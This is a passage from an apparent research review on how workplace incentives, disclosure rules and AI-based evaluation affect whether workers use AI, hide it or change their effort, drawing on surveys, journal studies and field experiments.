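The closest parallels are jobs where software already records how often people defer to it. Almog mentions radiologists whose supervisors can see how rarely they depart from the AI's diagnosis, and judges whose colleagues can see how often they override a risk score. Coding assistants that add their own name to a programmer's work are similar. He expects the effect to be stronger in ordinary workplaces than on Upwork, because few managers promise to judge people on accuracy alone.

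### When the employer rewards AI use

The same model covers employers who want workers to use AI more. If evaluators reward reliance on AI, the cut-off rises above κ, and workers follow the AI even when they are more likely to be right themselves. If each switch to the AI's answer earned a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, the cut-off in the example would be 0.95, so a worker who was 90% sure of her own label would still adopt the label of an AI that was right 85% of the time. In the model, accuracy is highest when nobody rewards or penalises reliance.

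Large technology companies have tried rewarding AI use. Fortune (2025) reported that in a June 2025 email, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that employees who embraced AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact". He also wrote that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon later set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard called KiroRank tracked how many tokens staff used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token.

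By May 2026, some Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Roytburg's *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (2026). Amazon said managers would not use the figures in performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that "managers are looking at it", as Human Resources Director recounts. Almog's workers also distrusted what they had been told about how they would be judged, but their distrust led them to use less AI.

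At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard named Claudeonomics that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by tokens used. Together they used more than 60 trillion in 30 days. The leaderboard came down in April 2026 after press reports. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Developers at Microsoft and Salesforce have also used tokens just to reach usage metrics, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

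This evidence comes from reporters and a few unnamed employees, so it can't show how common padding is. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured padding at a Chinese medical-device company by reading what staff typed. The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025, and only 14.8% tried it in the first month. From 31 March, the company required everyone to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. It warned staff the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it.

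The mandate got people to try the assistant. By the end of June, 59% had used it at least once, but the rest never had, despite the threat of a fine. Most users stopped as soon as they could. In any month, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Many also waited until the end of the month. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7% to 8% in the last few days.

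Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as repeated or unrelated to work. They counted a query as repeated only if it matched an earlier one by the same person word for word, so they missed lightly reworded duplicates. They also missed pointless questions about work topics, so the true share of padding was probably higher.

In July 2025 headquarters cut the target to 100 because staff complained that 200 took too much time. Headquarters hadn't looked at the queries, so it didn't know how much of its apparent success was padding. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding while others waited for formal instructions. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare staff under different targets in the same month.

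Where the target fell, the average employee sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a drop of 30%. Around 26 of those were repeated or off-task, so the number of genuine work queries barely changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because staff spent less time filling the quota or rushed less at the end of the month, though the data can't show which. The sales figures cover only eight branches, but the result held up in a statistical test designed for small numbers of groups. No branch abolished the target, so the comparison shows that a target of 100 was better than 200, but not whether having no target would have been better still.

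Padding is harder to detect where nobody can read the queries. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared token use with the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, for each of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains over five weeks that summer. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, she made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the heaviest users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as the lightest.

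The engineers weren't necessarily inflating their use. In nearly nine out of ten survey responses, technical staff had also used coding agents for work such as research and planning, which may never produce a commit. Agarwal and colleagues describe the evidence of employees inflating their use as anecdotal. They argue that a token count measures how much someone works through AI but is a poor measure of what she produced. It also doesn't record what each exchange was about, so a manager who sees that an engineer used a million tokens still can't tell whether AI wrote a particular design document. An employer that logs every worker's usage may therefore still need someone to disclose which pieces of work involved AI.

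Companies have started to change how they measure AI use. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (Irish Times, 2026) attributes the wider shift in incentives to rising costs. Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May 2026 and replaced it with a measure of AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald. In October it revised its guidance to tell software engineers that more AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). But Amazon kept its AI metrics while admitting that they were flawed (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

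Counting code that ships makes it harder for engineers to pad their AI use with trivial queries, but it still rewards an engineer for using AI on a change she could have written as quickly by hand. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). Workers could easily inflate the time saved, since usually only they know how long a job would have taken without AI. A worker who reported it honestly would also show her manager how much more work she could take on.

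## How much AI use stays hidden, and do disclosure rules reduce it?

Pollsters usually can't check how much AI use stays hidden, because only the worker knows the true answer. Their estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 1% of AI users to 63% of one group of workers, mostly because they asked different people and worded the question differently. Scientific papers give better evidence, because researchers can compare the AI use that authors declare with the AI text that software detects. General disclosure policies have produced few declarations in papers, but authors declare more when a publisher asks for a separate statement.

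### What the surveys asked

The largest survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*) and ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (TechInformed). Most of the other surveys come from companies that sell something related to the subject. WalkMe, whose software guides staff through other programs, polled workers in July 2025 and June 2026 (WalkMe, 2025; WalkMe, *The AI Confidence Trap*, 2026). Three more surveys come from CV-writing sites: Novorésumé (Kurtuy, *The AI Workplace Audit*, 2026), ResumeBuilder (*3 in 5 Workers Are Secretly Using AI*, 2026) and Resume Now (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). The software company Slingshot also ran one (BetaNews, *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use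 at work*).

| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Presenting AI content as their own or avoiding revealing AI use | 57% |
| WalkMe, July 2025 | 1,000 US workers who use AI | Claiming not to use AI, to avoid judgement | 49% |
| WalkMe, June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
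| Slingshot, in BetaNews | Employees | Keeping their AI use quiet | 45% |
| ResumeBuilder, April 2026 | US workers who had used AI to take over a coworker's tasks | Not telling their manager about AI's role | 62.8% |
| Novorésumé, in Kurtuy, February 2026 | 858 US full-time workers who use AI | Manager has no idea how much AI they use | 21.6% |
| Same survey | Same workers | Lying to their manager when asked | 7.6% |
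| Same survey | Same workers | Actively hiding their AI use | 1% |
| Resume Now, in Trade and Industry Development, April 2026 | Over 1,000 employed US adults | Using AI privately without telling their manager | 15% |

Some of these figures are closer when calculated as shares of all respondents. ResumeBuilder's 62.8% applies only to the 60.7% of respondents who had taken over a coworker's tasks with AI, so it equals about 38% of all respondents. Novorésumé's 21.6% applies only to AI users. Among all 1,000 workers surveyed, the share is about 19%, not far from Resume Now's 15%.

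According to ResumeBuilder's summary of its survey, 74.3% of workers at companies that had made layoffs had used AI to take over a coworker's tasks. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, an article for Deel, gave the same figure as the rate of concealment at those companies. The figure is therefore not evidence that layoffs make workers more secretive about using AI.

Much of the remaining spread comes from how the questions were worded. Novorésumé asked the same 858 people several questions and got answers from 1% to 21.6%. A further 30.5% said their manager knew that they used AI but not how much, and only 46.9% said their manager knew everything. A journalist could cite this survey to claim either that almost nobody hides AI use or that most workers keep at least some of it from their manager. Kurtuy also found that 17.4% had never been asked, and it is hard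 to call people secretive if nobody asked them.

The 57% in the Melbourne survey covers employees who said they had hidden their AI use or claimed the work as their own. Respondents rated how often they had done so at work from "never" to "very often", so the figure probably includes people who did so once or twice. Melbourne Business School's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, replaced the "or" with "and", so its readers would think that 57% of employees do both.

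Concealment may have fallen over the past year, but the evidence is weak. WalkMe reported that the share of workers who passed off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this as a decline in lying. However, WalkMe's 2025 release described that year's figure as the share who had claimed not to use AI. Someone can pass off a chatbot's memo as her own without denying that she uses AI. WalkMe either changed the question, which would mean the two years aren't comparable, or described one of the results wrongly.

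Workers' reasons for concealing AI use differ by age. In Slingshot's survey, those aged 18 to 28 who concealed it mostly feared that others would judge them (47%) or think they were cutting corners (44%). Older workers more often said they saw no need to mention it. Some workers also hide that they avoid AI. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), 26% of workers had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team.

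Perhaps a fifth of US workers have a manager who knows nothing about how much AI they use, and perhaps half of AI users have at some point let someone believe that AI work was their own. Outright lying seems much rarer.

### Why anonymous answers may still be too low

All of these surveys rely on people to admit something unflattering. The Melbourne researchers warned that even their anonymous survey may understate inappropriate use because of social desirability bias, the tendency of respondents to give answers that make them look good.

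Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), tried to measure hidden AI use by asking 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and other students' use, on the theory that people describe a habit they are ashamed of more honestly in others. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at 90%. According to Imas in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for other students was four to five days.

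University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that the two answers should roughly agree on average, because everyone who answered belonged to the same student body. The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates what could explain the gap between them. Many mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, and one thought students were afraid of expulsion.

Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. They see ChatGPT on other people's laptops and hear classmates talk about it, and The Hechinger Report notes that students have long overestimated how much their peers drink. The Hechinger Report also says that 90% of students answered that the average student uses AI. If the yes-or-no question was worded that way and 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, so a student who doesn't use it could answer both questions truthfully and still add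 to the gap. The difference in days per week is harder to explain this way. Based on the study, students probably under-report their AI use, but probably by less than 30 percentage points. Workers may differ from these students, whose university could expel them.

People also understate their AI use when they have nothing to be ashamed of. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how people said they would do small tasks with how they actually did them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. More than 21% used it to work out what day it would be two days after Monday. People also misremember how they have used AI. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described their AI use and then donated their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 correctly named the role in which they used AI most often, though 92% agreed that the analysis of their histories was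 accurate after seeing it.

An honest worker could therefore fill in a disclosure form wrongly. Better survey methods may not solve this. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review, found that techniques for drawing out honest answers can fail because they confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

### What freelancers tell their clients

For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and four colleagues compared what freelancers tell clients about AI with what clients want to be told. They interviewed 41 freelancers from five online platforms and surveyed another 100. They then asked 145 clients matching questions, had them write down their rules on AI, and showed those rules to 100 more freelancers.

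Passive disclosure was the most common practice among interviewees, at 39%. Another 22% mentioned AI but presented it as a supporting tool, like a spell-checker, and 20% decided project by project. Only 12% always volunteered that they used AI, and 7% never disclosed it.

In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of workers said they would. About 54% of workers thought disclosure was unnecessary, compared with 41% of clients.

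Most of the freelancers kept quiet not out of fear but because they thought AI was so common that announcing it would be awkward, like discussing with your boss which software you use to send emails. Nearly two-thirds also believed that clients could usually spot AI use from the work. Clients were much less sure, rating their own ability at 3.1 on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests the clients were right to be unsure, since consulting managers could barely tell ChatGPT's revisions from unaided briefs. A freelancer can therefore mislead a client while believing that the client already knows.

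The freelancers who read clients' rules each saw five, ranging from a ban on AI to full automation. The more a rule encouraged AI, the more willing they were to disclose using it. Under a ban, they often decided to stay silent because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rule. The clients who wrote the bans, however, expected to be told about any breach. The difference in disclosure is partly automatic, since a worker who obeys a ban has nothing to disclose. But most clients with permissive rules said they didn't need disclosure, so the clients who cared least about AI use would hear the most about it.

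The Melbourne survey also found that 67% of employees whose organisation banned generative AI had used AI in ways that break company policy, such as putting sensitive information into public tools. This compares with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The difference doesn't prove that bans cause misuse, because employers with more sensitive data are more likely to ban AI, and employees have fewer rules to break where there is no policy.

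Some workers also have more to lose from obeying a ban. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it. One couldn't press a series of buttons to find a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. Reporting the tool could have meant losing something that helped them do the job at all. Another participant, who sometimes manages other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' AI use when they seemed responsible about it.

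### When "minor" means something different to each side

Freelancers often misread clients' rules on AI, even when the rules were written down. They tended to overestimate how much AI use was allowed when clients banned it or limited it to minor tasks, and to underestimate it when clients encouraged it. They had the most trouble judging particular cases under rules that permitted some AI use.

Hwang and colleagues traced part of the problem to disagreement over which uses of AI are "minor" and which are "major". Workers and clients all agreed that proofreading and grammar checks were minor. Workers also considered drafting emails minor, but clients thought it was major if the email went to a customer or an employer. Workers considered data analysis minor as long as the data wasn't sensitive, while clients thought it was major for someone hired as a data scientist. Clients always saw idea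 generation as major, but many workers thought it was minor in early brainstorming.

Workers generally seem to have judged a task by what the AI did, and clients by the task's purpose. Suppose a marketing consultant asks a chatbot for ten campaign ideas, picks one and spends two weeks developing it. She might honestly report minor use, but her client, who hired her for the idea, might feel cheated.

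The rules were often unclear. Some "no AI" policies still allowed AI for administrative work or drafting, and others told workers to use "common sense". Freelancers who had seen explicit AI policies from earlier clients interpreted new ones more accurately, so clearer rules might help over time. Without rules, people guessed from the job itself, and one freelancer took 500 spreadsheet tasks due by the following Wednesday as permission to use AI. Hwang and colleagues relied on what people said they would do and did not observe any actual jobs.

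### What AI hides from colleagues

Clients mainly want to know how a piece of work was made, but colleagues use each other's work to judge more than that. In their August 2026 analysis of 1,250 interviews, Van Nuenen and colleagues identified five things that AI can hide: whose voice a text expresses, whether its sender can stand behind it, whether she was unsure, whether she was paying attention, and how much labour she put in. Concerns about voice came up in 62% of the interviews. Concerns about attention came up in 9%, which may be low because AI meeting tools are fairly new.

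People rarely worried about hiding uncertainty. Of the accounts that touched on it, 93% described creating or allowing a false impression. A medical student checked diagnoses with an AI tool before presenting them to a senior doctor, and asked it questions that the student was too nervous to ask in person. That may well improve the presentation, but the senior doctor loses a chance to notice and teach what the student doesn't know.

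Meetings have a similar problem. One project lead said colleagues participated less, and sometimes didn't join, because they expected AI to take notes. The notes left out tasks people had agreed to do and listed others nobody had assigned. Low attendance also leaves fewer people who can correct the notes.

Some workers try to make AI work look human. A nursery teacher gave an AI system some of her old reports to parents so that new ones would sound like her, then worried that a report she wrote herself would look worse. Another worker reworded AI reports in his own vocabulary and sometimes added a grammatical error so that colleagues would think a person had written them.

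Workers may also hide their AI use from some people and not others. A software developer said that the developers on his team shared their AI tools openly with one another but hid them from management. When one task took him 16 minutes, he told his employer nothing and kept the rest of the day for himself. The owner of a small handyman business realised that his graphic designer was passing his requests to an AI system. He didn't confront her, but he started writing his instructions as if he were prompting the software, and wondered whether he needed her. A worker found out in this way may lose work without ever learning why.

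Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that a rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use would miss much of this. Readers can notice that a message doesn't sound like its sender, and software can look for typical AI phrasing, but nothing in a finished memo shows how much effort went into it. The senior doctor would learn from a label that the student had used AI, but not that the student had been unsure. The interviews are good evidence of how people explain what they do. In 83% to 86% of the cases they checked, two human coders agreed with the language model about whether a concern was present.

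### What happens when journals require disclosure

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. By January 2025, about 70% of the journals required authors to disclose AI use in writing, and only 27 banned it. The estimated share of AI text rose quickly from 2023, just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

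That result shows that the policies didn't discourage AI use, but most of them weren't meant to. A better test is whether authors disclosed it. Authors disclosed using AI to help with writing in only 76 (about 0.1%) of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 for which He and Bu had the full text. By the first quarter of 2025, the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%, but the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times that.

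The true gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, although many journals ask for a statement just before the references. The 40-to-1 ratio also divides an estimated share of AI content by a share of papers, so it doesn't mean exactly that 40 authors used AI for each one who disclosed it. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some of the papers may predate the rules.

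Even so, the policies seem to have had little effect on disclosure. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy. About 70% of journals had one, so the share would be roughly the same if policies made no difference, unless the sampled papers were spread very unevenly across journals.

How a publisher asks authors to disclose AI use may matter more than whether it has a policy. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted disclosure statements anywhere in an article outside the reference list and found them in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. They were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors to include a separate generative AI declaration in the manuscript. Authors who have to add a section about AI are more likely to think about the question than those who would have to find it in a page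 of guidelines.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Both conferences have disclosure policies. The rates aren't directly comparable with those for journals, because computer scientists are unusually open about AI and the ICLR figure includes some statements that no AI was used. But they show that many researchers will make such statements when the norms of their field support it.

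Many of the statements were not very informative. The 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones didn't. Authors most often disclosed that AI had polished their text or edited their code, which the respondents felt less need to know about. Polishing may be what most authors use AI for, or it may be the easiest use to admit. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, but most of them borrow their rules from four professional societies, none of which specified what details a statement should contain.

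Evidence from software is thinner and mostly self-reported. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) surveyed eleven teams in one software organisation. Respondents could say that they knew the AI policy and followed it, but not that they knew it and didn't follow it. Software projects that require a label on AI-written code should be easier to study because many of them publish every change, but an unlabelled change could mean either that a person wrote the code or that someone ignored the rule. Some coding assistants add their own name to each change, which leaves a record that doesn't depend on the programmer's memory, as long as the programmer doesn't delete it.

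### How far to trust detection

Testing whether people obey a disclosure rule requires a way to detect AI use that doesn't rely on their disclosures, and all the available methods make mistakes. He and Bu mainly used a statistical method that finds the mix of human and AI writing that best explains the words in a large group of papers. This gives an estimate of how much AI writing the group contains without classifying individual papers. They found similar trends when they counted words that AI tends to use more than people do and when they used ZeroGPT, an online detector.

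A made-up example shows why detector errors matter more for individuals than for groups. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written reports and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and a company has 1,000 reports, 200 of them written by AI. The detector flags 160 AI reports and 40 human ones, so one in five accusations based on it would be wrong. If AI wrote only 20 of the reports, the detector flags 16 AI reports and 49 human ones, and about three-quarters of the accusations would be wrong.

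A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can estimate the true share of AI reports. In the first case the detector flags 20% of the reports. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 15%, and dividing that by 75%, the difference between the 80% detection rate and the false-positive rate, gives the true share of 20%. The method goes wrong if the error rates differ between groups. If the detector wrongly flags 15% of the human-written reports by people writing in a second language, it will flag 28% of all their reports, and the same calculation will put their AI use at about 31% instead of 20%.

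He and Bu acknowledge that their methods can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the habits of non-native writers, for AI text. That is a reason to be careful with their finding that AI text grew fastest in countries where English isn't the main language. The overall rise since 2023 is more certain, because scientists were already writing formulaic prose in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Their methods also can't distinguish a paper AI wrote from one whose grammar AI corrected. A chemist who drafted her own article and had a chatbot polish the English may therefore count towards the gap between detected and declared use, although some authors in her position reasonably doubt they have anything to declare. AI use is far more common than disclosure, but the gap doesn't measure how many authors broke a rule.

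Detectors also miss people who take care to avoid them. The nursery teacher whom Van Nuenen and colleagues describe deleted the many dashes from her AI reports because they revealed that she used AI. A technical writer in the same interviews said that his clients all wanted him to use AI but required text that detection software wouldn't flag. An employer that punished everyone whose work failed such a test would mostly catch careless users and some innocent people. Detection is more useful for estimating how much AI a whole department uses, which doesn't require accusing anyone.

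### Scaling the duty to AI's share of the work

Most disclosure rules distinguish only between using AI and not using it. Hwang and colleagues instead propose a "disclosure ladder". Minor uses would need no disclosure, and supporting uses would need a brief note. If AI contributed substantially, the worker would summarise how she used it. Fully automated work would need advance approval or an audit. A client could also require disclosure when AI's share of the work exceeds a set proportion.

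Mohapatra and Pruthi found some support for this idea among researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their respondents rated the need for disclosure at an average of 2.95 across 21 research tasks. Respondents thought authors should usually disclose AI use for generating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses, but only rarely for formatting references or suggesting a title. Whatever the task, they saw less need for disclosure when a person had led the work and checked the output closely. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore recommend sorting tasks into mandatory, recommended and optional disclosure, though they found wide disagreement about where particular tasks belonged.

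A graded disclosure rule would probably be somewhat fairer than a blanket one. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said AI had only proofread their text, so a blanket rule penalises workers for a use that both freelancers and clients consider minor. A graded rule would also suit the respondents of Wei and colleagues, who were more willing to disclose AI use when they could explain how limited it was. Readers who see fewer labels might also pay more attention to those that remain.

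AI's share of the work is a poor measure of how much readers need to know about its use. Suppose AI suggests a paper's hypothesis in a single sentence, and the scientist designs the study and writes 9,000 words about it. Another scientist does all the research and writing herself, then has AI polish every line. A rule based on how much text AI touched would require more detailed disclosure for the second paper, but the researchers in the survey would be much more interested in the first. Listing the tasks AI did avoids this problem better than giving a percentage.

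Any graded rule also relies on workers to grade their own AI use. Freelancers and clients already disagree about what counts as minor use, and people misremember how they use AI. Workers close to a threshold have a reason to place themselves below it, and detection tools can't show otherwise because they can't measure how much AI contributed to a particular document. Graded rules could therefore make disclosures more detailed but no more accurate. Hwang and colleagues call for experiments that compare graded disclosure with a simple yes or no.

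Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest specifying which parts of the work a person must do and who is entitled to know about them. This is easier to enforce than a percentage because a client can check some kinds of human work directly. If Deloitte's contract had required a named person to open every source cited in its report, the department could have picked ten footnotes at random and asked that person what the sources said.

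## How does effort change when workers learn that AI evaluates, manages or learns from them?

When an employer tells workers that AI rates them, sets their pay or learns from their work, some of them put in less effort or keep their methods to themselves. Learning that a machine is judging them has an effect of its own, so the system's feedback isn't necessarily the cause. That feedback may be better or worse than a manager's whether or not workers know it comes from AI. Most employers introduce a system and announce it at the same time, so their records don't separate the two effects.

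### Separating the feedback from the label

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of AI feedback from the effect of being told that feedback came from AI. The experiment took place at a large Asian finance company, before tools like ChatGPT existed. For a month, 265 newly hired call-centre workers each phoned 100 borrowers a day about overdue loans. They received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. An AI system produced about half of the emails, and experienced managers produced the rest. The company told about half of the workers that AI had reviewed their calls and the others that a manager had. It assigned these labels at random, so about half of them were false.

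Collectors who got feedback from the AI performed 12.9% better than those who got it from managers, regardless of which source they were told it came from. The AI and the managers each reviewed five calls per collector each day, but the AI found more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. Collectors who believed their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of its actual source. They trusted its quality less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Assuming the two effects simply combine, switching to AI feedback would raise performance by about 7% if the company told collectors about the AI, and by 12.9% if it falsely attributed the feedback to managers.

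The drop was smaller among collectors who had been at the company longer, which Tong and colleagues attribute to those collectors' stronger ties to it. They suggest that companies give veterans feedback from AI and novices feedback from human managers. But every collector was still on probation, with three months' service on average, so the pattern may not hold for people who have worked somewhere for ten years.

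The set-up may also have kept the drop small. The collectors had a fixed number of calls to make, so they couldn't respond by making fewer. The managers who reviewed calls had no say over promotion or dismissal, and an AI system that helped decide who kept their job might have alarmed the collectors more.

### Effort before any feedback arrives

*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) measured effort before any evaluation took place, so it captured only the reaction to being told who would evaluate the work. The researchers recruited 1,491 Americans on Prolific who had agreed to give a few minutes to a good cause, and asked them to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They truthfully told each volunteer that either a group of people or an AI algorithm would judge how effective the message was. Some volunteers could also earn up to $1 depending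 on their score, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers timed the writing without telling the volunteers.

Across all volunteers, AI evaluation had only small effects, which could be due to chance. The effect was clearer when Abel and colleagues split the volunteers by commitment, as they had planned. Before the task, volunteers had rated from 0 to 100 how much the US government should prioritise food shortages over other social problems. AI evaluation cut writing time by 11% to 14% among those with below-median ratings and had no detectable effect on the others. The table shows how many seconds longer or shorter volunteers wrote than those in the same commitment group who had human judges and no performance pay. A typical message took just under five minutes.

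| | Less committed | More committed |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, performance pay | +30 | +55 |
| AI judge, no performance pay | −36 | +22 |
| AI judge, performance pay | −10 | +46 |

Performance pay raised effort under both human and AI judges, but it didn't close the gap between them. Less committed volunteers wrote for 36 seconds less under the AI judge without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it. An organisation could therefore recover most of the lost effort by paying for performance, but it would get more effort for the same money with human judges. Among more committed volunteers, the differences between human and AI judges were small enough to be due to chance.

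The less committed workers also put less effort into optional work. Without performance pay, they spent 16% less time on an optional request for campaign hashtags when AI was the judge. The effect on the quality of their messages is less certain. Raters scored the same group's messages about 3.5 points lower out of 100, but writing time predicted quality only weakly, so some of the lost time may not have affected quality.

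Volunteers thought the AI was less fair, less transparent and worse at spotting effective messages than human judges. Abel and colleagues found that the last belief explained more of the drop in effort than the other two, but only about 10 of the 41 seconds lost. Most of the drop therefore had some other cause, perhaps a dislike of being judged by a machine.

One group learned that the AI had instructions to reward sympathetic, emotionally moving and relatable messages, as a person might. These volunteers believed it, but they didn't spend more time writing or think better of the evaluation. A week later, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median. Even among those who scored above it, volunteers judged by AI considered their judge less fair and less effective than volunteers judged by people did.

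These volunteers wrote one message for a charity and could leave at any time, while employees have wages and careers at stake. Commitment probably also varies more between jobs than it did among these volunteers. Few debt collectors, for example, are likely to care as much about overdue loans as some of these volunteers cared about hunger.

### Lower pay without complaint

AI can also set pay, and workers may accept lower pay from a machine than from a person. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. In each of three ten-minute rounds, 382 experienced players tried to make an iron pickaxe. A manager then rated each player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, for which the player earned nothing,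 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

Some players had a human manager, a participant who had excelled in a training phase. Others had a human manager who received recommendations from an AI system that applied explicit rules about how fast a player progressed. That AI system managed a third group directly, and a different system, trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, managed a fourth.

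| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 11 cents | Both lower |

Under a human manager, players who got a lower rating than they had given themselves thought it unfair. Under the rule-based AI, that reaction was much weaker, and their motivation held up. The reaction returned when a person delivered ratings that the same AI had influenced. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in a decision made by software. They warn that AI could become a tool of "silent exploitation" because it could let employers cut pay without provoking the anger they normally have to fear.

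The 40% cut looks less dramatic given how generously the human managers rated players. They rated players as advanced 46% of the time, though only 31% of players had described themselves as advanced. The managers earned a fixed 50 cents a round, so generous ratings didn't reduce their pay. A supervisor with a pay budget might have given ratings closer to the AI's.

The evidence that motivation didn't fall is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Dong and colleagues asked players how motivated they felt and found no reliable drop under the rule-based AI, but the margin of error includes a drop as large as the one under the harsher AI. Players also couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't learn that a human manager was paying other people more, which warehouse workers would probably find out within a week.

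### Why the experiments disagree

Dong and colleagues blame much of the conflict among earlier findings on unrealistic study designs. Many studies ask people to imagine an AI manager, or only pretend that AI is rating them, and people can dislike the idea of AI more than the experience of it. Participants also often do an unfamiliar task once for a fixed fee, so they have no sense of what rating they deserve and lose nothing from a bad one.

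Realistic experiments can still disagree because they measure different things. Abel and colleagues measured how long people wrote when they were free to stop, so a worker who resented the software could simply stop sooner. Tong and colleagues measured the performance of collectors who had to make 100 calls, so a resentful worker could respond only by learning less from the feedback or putting less effort into each call. Dong and colleagues relied on what players said about their motivation.

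The type of task probably matters too. Software can measure how fast someone makes a pickaxe, but people may doubt that it can judge whether a fundraising message is moving, which is a matter of taste. Workers also compare the AI with the manager they would otherwise have. Dong and colleagues cite studies in which people responded well to AI management because they expected human managers to be biased. An employee whose supervisor has favourites might welcome the same announcement that discourages a colleague on a better-run team.

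### When the AI learns from the work

The collectors' fear for their jobs may have been reasonable even though their system only coached them. An employer that records calls to assess its workers can also use the recordings to train software to make the calls.

Employers have long wanted this kind of knowledge. Sarah O'Connor, in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), compares collecting it to the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers with stopwatches onto American factory floors in the early 20th century to write down what workers knew. Employers can now use recording software for much of this observation.

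In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 full-time US workers one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one video explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of workers. Those who saw it were 35% more reluctant to share what they knew with their employer, on an index that combined several kinds of sharing, such as documenting their work or accepting more monitoring. They were also 19% more likely to say they would slow down, do worse work or avoid monitored systems if their employer watched them, but that difference could be due to chance.

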